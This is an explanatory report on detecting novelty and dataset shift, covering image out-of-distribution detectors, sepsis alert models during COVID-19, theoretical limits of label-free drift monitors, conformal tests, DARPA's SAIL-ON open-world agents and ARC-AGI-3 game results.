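With DINOv3 features, the average AUROC over nine pairs of image sets was about 0.99. Barkley and colleagues compared the distance-based detector with a more elaborate one of their own across 59 combinations of network and task. Neither detector was consistently better with weak networks, and the two performed almost equally with strong ones. The elaborate detector reached an AUROC of 0.943 with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one. These sets contain similar objects, like the pair on which the older density models performed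 close to chance.

Tests with many classes are harder, and researchers often report them with a different measure: the share of unfamiliar pictures that pass as familiar when the threshold is set to let 95% of familiar pictures through. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists 42.7% for one method, with familiar pictures from ImageNet-1k, a standard set with 1,000 classes. The method compares each picture with the names of the known classes, using CLIP, a network trained on pictures with their captions.

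In such benchmarks the unfamiliar pictures usually come from a different collection, so a detector may be reacting to a difference in style. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) removed this clue by taking unfamiliar pictures from ImageNet-1k itself. Other annotators had rechecked the 50,000 ImageNet-1k validation pictures and found no suitable class for 2,597 of them. Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined these and kept the 655 that clearly show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) labelled "electric ray".

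Every combination of classifier and detector accepted at least 51% of these pictures as normal at the 95% setting. The largest DINOv3 model, with a classifier on top, accepted 64.4%, or about 422 of the 655. The set is deliberately hard, because people had already mistaken every picture in it for a known class. More than half show a close relative of the labeled class, such as another species of the same genus.

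Pretrained networks such as CLIP are also weak on specialised pictures. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), CLIP classified only 20.3% of the familiar pictures correctly on a task called Almond, and detectors based on it generally did worse than specialised methods. *ICONIC-444* concludes that such networks can't be a universal solution.

It is often unclear whether a detector should flag changes that leave the class the same. A scan from another hospital's machine comes from a new distribution, but doctors would want the classifier to read it correctly. Li and colleagues found that training a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar pictures lowered its accuracy on familiar objects with altered appearance by more than 10%.

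### What the features leave out

A network's features usually lose information about the pictures it is given. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Using the distance between features to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, close to guessing. Nothing in the training had required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its features for dogs were mixed with those for cats, and no score computed from those features could separate them well. Much larger networks lose less information, but even with the largest version of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, a classifier that Li and colleagues trained on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures fell more than 5% short of a perfect AUROC on a hard set.

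Keeping more features does not solve the problem either, because irrelevant ones obscure the useful ones. In another experiment, Li and colleagues used only the 32 feature directions that best revealed one set of unfamiliar pictures. This improved detection of that set but worsened detection of textures and of plants and animals. The best features therefore depend on the kind of novelty, which nobody knows beforehand.

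A novelty score thus depends on a representation that must be chosen separately. Using a pretrained network's features instead of pixels made the house numbers easy to detect, but researchers knew that these features were suitable because they had tested them on pictures they already knew to be unfamiliar. If the features do not capture the relevant difference, as with the dogs, the scores look normal and do not show that a different representation is needed.

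## Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

Researchers who test image detectors choose the unfamiliar pictures themselves, but hospitals that already relied on prediction models had no such preparation when COVID-19 arrived in early 2020. Some of these models predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. COVID-19 can cause fever, a fast pulse and fast breathing, which are also early signs of sepsis.

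### Alerts in 24 hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model, a product of the medical records company Epic Systems, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. As Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the score is meant to be the patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours. The University of Michigan's hospital set its alert threshold at 6, and many other hospitals use 5 or 6.

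Such models often give false alerts even in ordinary times. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. Only 14.5% of alerts were correct at a threshold of 25.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the Epic model's alerts from November 2019 to April 2020 at hospitals in four health systems, in Ann Arbor, New York, Boston and St. Louis. They used a threshold of 6 at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case.

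| Week beginning, in days after first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first and fifth rows, the number of patients fell by 35% while the number of alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with alerts rose partly because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and those patients are usually less ill. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share from 9% to 14%. But it would not have added any alerts, so the extra 410 a day must have another source, such as sicker patients.

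Wong and colleagues did not measure how many alerts were correct, so their figures show that staff had more alerts to deal with, but not that the model had become less accurate. Alerts rose fairly consistently at larger hospitals, while the pattern at smaller ones was mixed.

Nurses at Michigan were the first to notice the problem. They reported more alerts than they could handle, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told Piatek that the nurses' reports were the main reason for the later count of alerts.

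### Two explanations for the extra alerts

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe the same episode in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter to a medical journal. They call the alerts spurious and give two explanations. The patients' demographic characteristics had changed, which is virtual drift, and the pandemic had "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis", which is real drift.

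The second explanation is plausible, because fever suddenly had another common cause. But the letter gives no figures on either kind of drift, so the claim of real drift depends on the judgement of the hospital's clinicians. Wong and colleagues' study does not independently support that claim, since Singh co-wrote both publications.

A correct alert could also have led to the wrong treatment. Severe COVID-19 can cause sepsis, but Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis. The antibiotics used to treat bacterial sepsis do not work against a virus.

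New diseases can also produce too few alarms. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* cites Google Flu Trends, a program that estimated flu levels in the United States. The program relied heavily on the usual seasonal pattern and missed the H1N1 pandemic, which did not follow it.

### Emergency admissions in Southampton

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, did measure accuracy. They used records of 82,402 visits to the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital in England between April 2019 and April 2020. Their model predicts whether the hospital will admit a patient or send them home, using what staff know when they first assess the patient, such as age, main complaint, means of arrival and vital signs. It consists of many small decision trees,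 each correcting errors made by the ones before it.

They trained the model on the first 40,309 visits and tested it on the next 37,367, which came before the national lockdown of 23 March 2020, and on 4,726 visits after it. The AUROC for telling admitted patients from discharged ones fell from 0.856 to 0.826, a statistically significant but small drop. Even the lower figure is within the range of 0.81 to 0.93 that *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* gives for models of this kind.

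Another common measure, average precision, improved during the pandemic. Precision is the share of predicted admissions that are correct, and it tends to rise when more patients need admission, even if the model is no better at distinguishing them from other patients. But with the threshold set to catch 75% of admissions, the model wrongly predicted admission more often than before.

Duckworth and colleagues also used Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the inputs, to track how much the model relied on each one. Breathing rate gained importance in December 2019, possibly because of flu, and again in March 2020. In the first weeks of March the model's accuracy had not yet fallen measurably, although patients and staff were already behaving differently. They therefore suggest that Shapley values could give an early warning. They also write that they can formally detect only changes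 in the inputs, not in the relation between inputs and outcome.

### A disease without a column

The structure of the Southampton records changed. At first the hospital's list of complaints had no entry for COVID-19, so staff more often chose vague entries such as "unwell adult" and recorded specific signs, such as very low blood oxygen, in another field. The hospital later added a COVID-19 entry, which a model trained before the pandemic would treat as missing information.

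Coronavirus test results were a new variable. No test for this virus existed before 2020, so earlier records contained no results, and models trained on those records had no weight for this variable. A program that looks for new classes, such as ECSMiner, would also have had trouble, because many COVID-19 patients had the same signs as patients with familiar infections.

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a month, of whom 200 have a fever and fast breathing. Before COVID-19, 40% of these 200 have bacterial sepsis. Afterwards the signs are just as common, but only 10% of patients with them have bacterial sepsis. The hospital sends an alert for any patient whose estimated chance of bacterial sepsis is at least 20%.

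| Patients with the signs | Number | Bacterial sepsis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new disease | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Afterwards | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Afterwards, positive virus test | 150 | 5 | 3% |
| Afterwards, negative virus test | 50 | 15 | 30% |

The old model still gives all 200 patients a score of 40%, so it sends 200 alerts, 180 of them false. If the hospital retrains the model on new records with the old columns, all 200 scores fall to 10%. That figure is correct, but the model now sends no alerts for this group and misses all 20 septic patients. If the hospital adds a column for the test, the model sends 50 alerts and finds 15 of the 20.

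### Why the inputs cannot show the change

Before the hospital can retrain the model, someone has to notice that it is out of date. In this example, a short proof shows that no monitor can detect this from the model's inputs alone.

Let x₁ to xₙ be the recorded inputs of n patients. A monitor is a rule t that equals 1 if it raises an alarm for this list of patients and 0 if it does not. The probability of an alarm is

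P(alarm) = Σ P(x₁, …, xₙ) × t(x₁, …, xₙ)

where the sum runs over every possible list of inputs. The outcome Y does not appear in the formula. If the distribution of the inputs stays the same, every term stays the same, and so does the probability of an alarm. A monitor that raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary months will also raise an alarm in 5% of months after the change, which is no better than an alarm at random.

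More elaborate monitors have the same limit. The model's scores, confidence and Shapley values, and any novelty score, are all functions of the inputs, so their distributions are the same before and after. However, the proof requires the distribution of the whole list to stay the same, not just that of each patient. If a new disease brought feverish patients to the hospital in clusters, a monitor could detect the clusters.

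Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, extends this to cases where the inputs do change somewhat. Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of the list of inputs before and after the change, and let A be the set of lists for which the monitor raises an alarm. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates before and after the change, is

½ × (1 − P₀(A) + P₁(A)) ≤ ½ × (1 + δ)

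where δ is the total variation distance between P₀ and P₁. The inequality holds because δ is also the largest amount by which the two distributions can differ on the probability of any set. If δ is 0, the best possible monitor is right half the time. If δ is 0.2, it is right at most 60% of the time, however clever the score.

Sanderink does not present the basic limit as new, and others state it too. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), who work at the payment company American Express, write in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that without labels a detector can find virtual drift, or a mixture of virtual and real drift, but not real drift alone.

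### Tests on loans, shares and data streams

The limit matters most where outcomes arrive late. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, gives delays of 30 to 180 days for payment fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. Until the outcomes arrive, an error-based detector such as DDM has no errors to track.

Solozobov tested four monitors that need no labels on 1.37 million loans from the American lender Lending Club. The model learned from loans from 2008, and the monitors compared each later year up to 2018 with 2008. Two measured shifts in the inputs and in the model's scores, and the other two measured how uncertain its predictions were. In one test, Solozobov reversed the recorded outcomes of some loans, from 3% of them in 2009 to 25% from 2013 onwards. Randomly reversing 25% of outcomes would raise a recorded default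 rate of 20% to 35%. The reversals did not change any monitor's reading in any year.

This result was certain in advance because the monitors never used the outcomes, and Solozobov presents it as a check that no labels had leaked into them. On the unaltered loans, the inputs had already shifted past the alarm threshold in 2009. From 2012 all four monitors were above their thresholds every year, so an alarm gave the lender little information.

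Sanderink studied a model that ranks up to 100 US stocks linked to AI by their expected returns. A second model estimated how wrong each stock's ranking would be. Sanderink tested whether these estimates, pooled over all the stocks, could identify the days on which the whole ranking failed. Their AUROC was about 0.55, close to guessing. The same approach reached an AUROC of 0.955 on 10,000 artificially degraded photographs. When Sanderink kept the photographs the same and changed only the labels, the AUROC fell to exactly 0.5, as the proof requires.

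Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, reviewed ten detectors that work without labels. They ran seven on 11 real data streams and left out the other three, which were too slow or depended on chance. According to Solozobov, the benchmark confirmed that such detectors miss a change in the relation between inputs and outcome unless the inputs also shift.

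Another approach uses disagreement between models as a substitute for labels. In *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles*, Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) had a group of models label new records, trained copies of the group on the reversed labels, and compared how much the copies' members disagreed on two successive batches. This worked fairly well with neural networks. With decision trees, a standard choice for streams of tabular data, it did consistently worse than detectors that track errors. The researchers suggest that the trees grow new branches but rarely revise old ones, so their disagreement is a poor measure of what they could still learn.

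### A large change that did no harm

Monitors that use the outcomes can also miss changes. Conformal prediction produces ranges of likely outcomes and guarantees how often they will contain the true one, as long as the order of the examples carries no information. For each example, it scores how typical the outcome y is for the input x, then calculates a p-value, the share of examples so far that are no more typical. If the order carries no information, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

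A conformal test martingale checks this by betting that the p-values are unevenly distributed, starting with a stake of 1. If they are evenly distributed, the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, so a large stake is strong evidence of a change.

Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, constructed a drastic change that this test cannot detect. X and Y both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ½, so the expected value of Y for a given x is

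mean of Y + ½ × (x − mean of X)

With both means at 0, the expected value of Y given X = x is x/2. If the mean of X moves to 20 and the mean of Y to 10, the expected value is 10 + ½(x − 20), which is still x/2. In a simulation with 10,000 examples before this change and 10,000 after, the p-values stayed evenly distributed and the stake did not grow. When both means moved to 2 instead, the expected value became x/2 + 1, and the stake grew to more than 10²⁵⁵.

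This is the reverse of the sepsis example. The inputs moved by 20 standard deviations, but the relation between X and Y stayed the same, so the predictions were as good as before and missing the change did no harm. Solozobov mistakenly cites it as the opposite case, in which the inputs stay the same and the relation changes. A monitor that compared only the inputs would have detected the change at once and raised an unnecessary alarm.

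Some changes that such a test misses are harmful. In *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026), Hallberg Szabadváry trained a classifier on handwritten digits and used its confidence in its answer as the score. He then replaced each digit in a stream with a letter picked at random from the five handwritten letters with the closest scores. The stake behaved just as it had with digits, even though the classifier can only answer with a digit and so got every letter wrong. The test easily detected letters chosen without regard to their scores.

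In this case the inputs changed, but the score did not reflect the difference. In general, if the examples are independent, a test based on one fixed score misses every shift that leaves the distribution of that score the same. The best score for detecting a particular shift is a likelihood ratio, which again requires guessing what the new data will look like.

### Moving inputs, late outcomes and clinicians

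One reply to the proof is that real changes seldom leave the inputs unchanged. The pandemic changed them in Southampton, where there were fewer walk-in patients, the average age rose, and staff recorded vital signs more often. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a monitoring program for hospital data detected the pandemic as a shift. The extra sepsis alerts were also evidence that the inputs had changed, because the model calculates its score from those inputs.

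Such a signal shows that the patients are different, but not whether the model's predictions for them are wrong. The same monitoring program detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that heart damage releases into the blood. Finlayson and colleagues explain in their supplement that a positive result on the older tests almost always meant a heart attack, while the newer tests can be positive in various conditions. So a model could need updating after such a switch even if its inputs look much the same.

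A second reply is that outcomes eventually arrive, and a few are enough to detect a large change. In the invented hospital, staff could check 20 patients with the signs, about three days' worth, and raise an alarm if four or fewer had sepsis. If the true share with sepsis were still 40%, this check would give a false alarm about 5% of the time. If the share had fallen to 10%, the check would detect the change about 96% of the time. The hospital would still have to wait for the diagnoses, which might take a few more days.

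Monitors can detect failures sooner by using partial outcomes. Sanderink's model predicts returns over 20 trading days, and a monitor that used returns from only part of that period identified failures with an AUROC of 0.796. It raised alarms a median of 25 trading days earlier than a monitor based on complete outcomes. But in a simulation on past data, a strategy that used outcomes to decide when to stop trading had a lower ratio of return to risk than one that never stopped (1.88 against 2.73).

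Outcomes may come too late to help a lender who has to wait up to three years for them, or a hospital in the first weeks of a pandemic. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* makes this point about models that predict deaths, using more than 109,000 cases from a German university hospital. Nobody could foresee at the start of the pandemic how far the data would shift, so researchers could adjust the models only afterwards.

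Clinicians can get information that the model lacks by following the news, ordering a new test or examining the patient. Finlayson and colleagues advise them to watch for disagreements between a model's predictions and their own judgement, and advise hospitals to make such disagreements easy to report.

This worked at Michigan, where nurses reported a rise in the number of alerts, but in the invented hospital that number stays at 200 a month and only the share of false alerts changes, from 60% to 90%. Nurses who already expect about six in seven alerts to be false, as in the study of 31,951 hospital stays, might take a long time to notice that their model had got worse.

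## Games whose rules change partway through

A nurse who doubts a sepsis alert can examine the patient or order a test, but the model behind the alert only receives records. A robot or a game-playing program, like the nurse, can try something and see what happens. From 2019 to 2023 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded a program on such agents called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). Its researchers deliberately created new variables and rule changes, many of them in games, whereas drift researchers had mostly encountered them by accident in their data.

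### Four abilities and four kinds of change

*Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) illustrates the problem with an underwater vehicle built for coastal waters that enters a region with unfamiliar kelp, strong currents and a volcanic vent, where its knowledge no longer fits. In the task Langley calls open-world learning, an agent starts with knowledge that works well enough in some range of environments, but then the environment changes suddenly and without notice, and the agent performs worse. From limited experience, it has to find out when the change happened and what revised knowledge would make its performance acceptable again.

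He divides this into four abilities. Suppose the vehicle starts to veer to the right.

- Performance is the use of existing knowledge to pursue a goal, such as collecting objects from the seabed.
- Monitoring compares observations with expectations, and so notices the veering.
- Diagnosis proposes causes, such as a cross current or a misaligned propeller, and chooses between them.
- Repair revises only the faulty part, for example by making the steering take account of currents.

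A drift detector such as DDM has the second ability and a crude form of the fourth. It does not diagnose the cause of errors, so it discards the old classifier whatever the cause. Langley considers learning from scratch unacceptable for a vehicle in trouble. He assumes that a change affects only some aspects of the environment, so most of the old knowledge is still good. Reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour through trial and reward, can need millions of runs, and the vehicle may not survive many encounters with the vent.

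Langley also sorts the changes into four kinds. A change in space and time might enlarge the area, turn a flat surface into a sphere, or reverse the currents. A change in structures adds or removes categories of objects or their attributes. A change in processes adds or removes a mechanism, such as hail storms or the ability to jump, or alters the speed of an existing one. A change in constraints affects natural laws, the goals of other agents, or social norms, such as the rules of a race.

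Langley's term "structures" is narrower than "structural change" in this report, which also includes new mechanisms and new goals. Each of his four kinds of change also includes milder cases. For example, a faster current changes a number in the vehicle's model, while a current that drains the battery through an unknown chemical reaction requires a new entry. He suggested testing the hypothesis that agents recover more easily from changes to categories and attributes than from changes to interactions and capabilities.

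### Eight kinds of novelty, with chess examples

The SAIL-ON researchers revised their list of novelty types several times. A 2019 presentation had nine types. The final version has eight, and Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with chess in *Introduction to open-world AI*.

| Type | Example in chess |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
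| Actions | The opponent takes more time per move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Capturing an opponent's piece removes the agent's own piece |
| Environment | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | To win, a player must capture one piece of each type |
| Events | Captured pieces return to the game after a delay |

The types of change differ greatly in how much the agent must relearn. An opponent with a new opening plays legal moves with different frequencies, which is a change in distribution. An opponent who thinks for longer doesn't change which move is best. But if the agent loses its own piece whenever it captures, most of what it knows about exchanges is wrong, although the board and pieces look the same.

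The hierarchy sorts changes by what has changed. NovGrid, a set of small grid worlds that Balloch and colleagues published in 2022, also sorts them by their effect on the best solution. Suppose an agent has learned to fetch a yellow key and open a door. If the door now needs two keys, the best solution gets longer, and the change is a barrier. If the door no longer has a lock, the best solution gets shorter, and the change is a shortcut. If the door now needs a blue key that is just as near, the best solution has different steps but the same length, and the change is a delta.

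An agent can easily miss a new shortcut, because it keeps fetching the key, the door keeps opening, and its score stays the same. Langley's problem statement starts from a fall in performance, so it leaves out such changes.

### How a SAIL-ON trial works

In SAIL-ON, ten teams built agents and six others designed the changes used to test them, with a firewall between the two groups. Holder and colleagues explain that in earlier work one group had often done both jobs, so the changes were not really unexpected. The tennis program benefited from this, since its designers knew how doubles differs from singles. The SAIL-ON domains included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds, the shooting game VizDoom and image recognition. By the end, each agent had to handle all eight types of change in three domains and in a separate military one.

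Before a trial, the agent and a baseline agent with no means of dealing with novelty both learn the ordinary game. The trial begins with ordinary games, and at some point the evaluators introduce a change without telling the agent and continue recording the results. They repeat the trial many times with the change at different points.

Three measures concern detection: the share of trials in which the agent reports novelty only after the change, the number of games it needs to do so, and the share of trials with a false alarm. Two ratios concern recovery. The first is novelty reaction performance (NRP):

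NRP = agent's performance after the change / baseline's performance before the change

The second is performance task improvement (PTI):

PTI = agent's performance after the change / (agent's performance after + baseline's performance after)

For example, suppose the baseline wins 80% of its games before the change and 30% afterwards. The new agent also drops to 30% at first, but it learns and wins 60% of the 200 games after the change. The evaluators compute the ratios for all these games and for the first or last tenth of them.

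| Games after the change | Agent wins | Baseline wins | NRP | PTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 | 30% | 30% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| All 200 | 60% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Last 20 | 75% | 30% | not used | 0.71 |

An NRP of 1 means the agent does as well as the baseline did in the ordinary game, and a PTI of 0.5 means it does no better than the baseline in the changed game.

Each ratio can mislead by itself. If the baseline loses every game after the change, an agent that wins one game in 200 has a perfect PTI of 1, but its NRP is close to 0. NRP doesn't account for how well the new agent played before the change. An agent that won 95% of ordinary games and wins 76% of changed ones has an NRP of 0.95, although its win rate fell by a fifth.

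### What the program learned

Holder and colleagues draw several lessons from the three evaluations, without giving figures. The most surprising is that recovery did not depend directly on accurate detection. Some agents did well without detecting any change, because their approach did not rely on the details that had changed. For instance, swapping the places of rooks and bishops would not disrupt a chess program that works out every position by looking ahead, but it would disrupt one that plays from a book of openings. Detection also takes resources that an agent could use for playing, so the agent has to balance the two.

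Characterising the novelty did not significantly help agents adapt. The final phase required them to say which type of novelty they had met, in a vocabulary agreed with the evaluators. These labels might have been too general to help. A chess program told that "an interaction has changed" still has to learn that it now loses a piece whenever it captures one, and once it has learned that, it no longer needs the label. This result counts against naming a change in general terms, but we can conclude less from it about diagnosis in Langley's sense, where the agent identifies the particular part of its model that is wrong.

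It also mattered whether a system could act or only watch. An agent in a game gets feedback from every move and can choose moves to learn something, while an image classifier, like a drift detector, has to request labels.

The firewall kept the tests hidden, which made the results hard for reviewers to check. The researchers also found no way to measure beforehand how difficult a change would be. In a related study, Pinto and colleagues changed the physics of an Angry Birds simulator and found that people adapted better than the AI agents tested.

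### A cart, a pole and changes that do no harm

CartPole, a standard test problem, shows why the difficulty of a change is hard to guess. An agent pushes a cart left or right every 0.02 seconds to keep a pole upright on it. The agent sees the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole, but not gravity, the length of the pole or the strength of its own pushes.

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* describes a pole-balancing agent that simulates each of its two possible pushes one step ahead and picks the one that leaves the pole closer to upright. The agent never learns, so its simulation still uses the old physics after a change. Changing gravity, the pole's length or the force of the pushes did not affect its score over a wide range. Only extreme changes did, such as making the push too weak to counter gravity.

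The usual CartPole equations show how this can happen. Suppose the pole leans 3 degrees to the right. The table gives the change in its angular speed after one push, in degrees per second. A negative number means the change is back towards upright.

| | Push right | Push left |
|---|---|---|
| Normal gravity | −15.8 | +17.7 |
| Double gravity | −14.9 | +18.6 |

The agent's forecast is wrong under double gravity, but the agent still ranks the two pushes correctly, which is all it needs. But a steady sideways force on the cart changes how often the agent should choose each push. If a force of 3 acts to the right and each push has a force of 10, the net force is 13 to the right when the agent pushes right and 7 to the left when it pushes left. The agent should then push left more often. A fixed agent doesn't, so its score falls as the sideways force grows. If that force exceeds 10, no agent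 can keep the pole up.

The framework therefore measures dissimilarity and regret separately. Dissimilarity is the average gap between the states that an agent trained in the old world predicts and the states that follow in the new one. Regret is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best action. The sideways force produces both, while double gravity produces some dissimilarity but no regret, so the framework calls it a managed novelty.

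A monitor that tracks the score would therefore miss the change in gravity. One that compares predictions with observations would detect it, because the predictions are off by about one degree per second after a single push. Which monitor is better depends on the agent's task. An agent that only has to balance this pole can ignore the change, and an alarm would waste its time. If it later has to throw something, it needs to account for the new gravity.

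Some changes escape both monitors. In one of the framework's examples, there is a second cart that the agent can't see and that never touches the first. Any change to the second cart is a novelty in the world, but no observation can reveal it, and it does no harm unless the task comes to depend on it.

The framework also rejects Langley's approach of listing the ways a world can change, because any set of worlds that a fixed list of changes can generate is itself a closed world. A theory built that way must therefore be incomplete. The framework instead counts a state as new if that state is sufficiently dissimilar from every state in the agent's past. Someone still has to choose the measure of dissimilarity, and the framework includes the caveat that only an oracle with access to the true measure and the whole history could apply the definition exactly.

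### Repairing a model

Mohan and colleagues built HYDRA, an agent that combines Langley's four abilities. According to Holder and colleagues, HYDRA plans its actions with a model of the environment, monitors its own behaviour, and detects when events diverge from its predictions. It then searches for changes that would make the model fit the observations again. Mohan and colleagues tested it on a Minecraft-like game, an Angry Birds simulator and a three-dimensional version of CartPole.

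The cart with the sideways force illustrates this kind of repair. With the pole upright and everything at rest, the old model predicts that one push in either direction changes the cart's speed by 0.195 metres per second. The agent observes a change of 0.254 after a push to the right and 0.137 after a push to the left, and it can compare several repairs.

| Candidate model | Push right | Push left |
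|---|---|---|
| Old model | +0.195 | −0.195 |
| Stronger pushes | +0.254 | −0.254 |
| Lighter cart | +0.254 | −0.254 |
| Sideways force of 3 | +0.254 | −0.137 |
| Observed | +0.254 | −0.137 |

After the push to the right, three repairs fit equally well, and the push to the left leaves only one. The agent can make that second push at once, whereas a passive observer would have to wait for it to happen.

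The agent finds the right repair only if its list of candidates includes a sideways force. Otherwise it has to choose a wrong one, perhaps stronger pushes, or treat the mismatch as noise. Other agents can consider a wider range of repairs. Coltrane, which Loyall and colleagues tested on Monopoly and VizDoom, writes small changes to its model as pieces of program code and searches for the smallest change that accounts for the observations. Zhao and colleagues go further in one respect. When a classifier's training data contain an unrecognised class under a familiar label, their method identifies new features that would separate the two. Zhou had found only one preliminary study of this case.

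Langley (2022), in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, argues that an open-world learning agent needs limits on the models it considers. Tighter limits let the agent learn from fewer examples, and it has few when its environment has changed. He proposes that an agent's knowledge should consist of concepts, maps, skills and natural processes, both before and after it revises its model. A drone that encounters a spider's web for the first time could add the web as a concept and "webs tangle rotors" as a process. He regrets that the phrase "open-world learning" has led some researchers to think the problem must be entirely unconstrained.

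So Langley's agent can acquire new content, but only in the four existing forms. That seems a reasonable restriction for a drone, since it is hard to think of a physical surprise that none of them could express. The drone's goals are harder to fit into these forms. If damaged rotors put its mission out of reach, should it look for another one? Langley compares this to an Olympic runner who injures a knee and takes up golf or coaching, and he says a complete theory should cover such changes too.

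### Unfamiliar games and general models

SAIL-ON ended in 2023, before general-purpose language models could play unfamiliar games well enough to be useful. In spring 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test of this ability using games without instructions. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a set of legal actions, and has to work out what the shapes are, what the actions do and what counts as winning.

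The score depends on how many actions the player needs. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. A score of 100% means completing every level in no more than the median number of actions. People can solve all of the games, but in March the best AI systems scored below 1%.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Test set-up | Score |
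|---|---|---|---|
| March | best model at launch | standard | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | provider adapter | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | standard | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | provider adapter | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the two figures for GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize's *Results* gives the 100%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes the standard score for the later model. Other companies' models also score near the top in *Results*, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

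In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The provider adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The dispute over this difference began in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history had tripled the model's score. With these settings, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standardized approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair.

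Both positions make sense, but the adapter is the more informative test of whether a program can accommodate new rules. An agent that loses its reasoning after every move has to work out again why it believed what it wrote down. Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, including none, while in the standard set-up it ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

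ARC Prize also examined how Astra played. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of the levels. It turned each game into a compact symbolic model, written in its own shorthand, of where the objects were, how they interacted and which actions should follow. In a different set-up, where it could run code, it wrote software for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding its way, then added combat rules and later a model of the moving patrols. Another program checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. This is recognisably Langley's monitoring and repair, but without a list of possible repairs written by people.

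Zeng and colleagues had built this procedure into a set-up for earlier models. It makes a model decide which parts of the picture are objects and which properties matter, then write the rules of change as a program and test them against the record of play. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% without any change to its weights, the numbers fixed in training. Zeng and colleagues reran the games with low scores and kept the better result, which raises the second figure slightly but can't account for the gap.

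Smaller systems have followed. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that runs on a single graphics processor without internet access and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. It tests guesses about a game with short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, refuted guesses and useful scripts. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games, so everything the system learns about a game is in its files and current context. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

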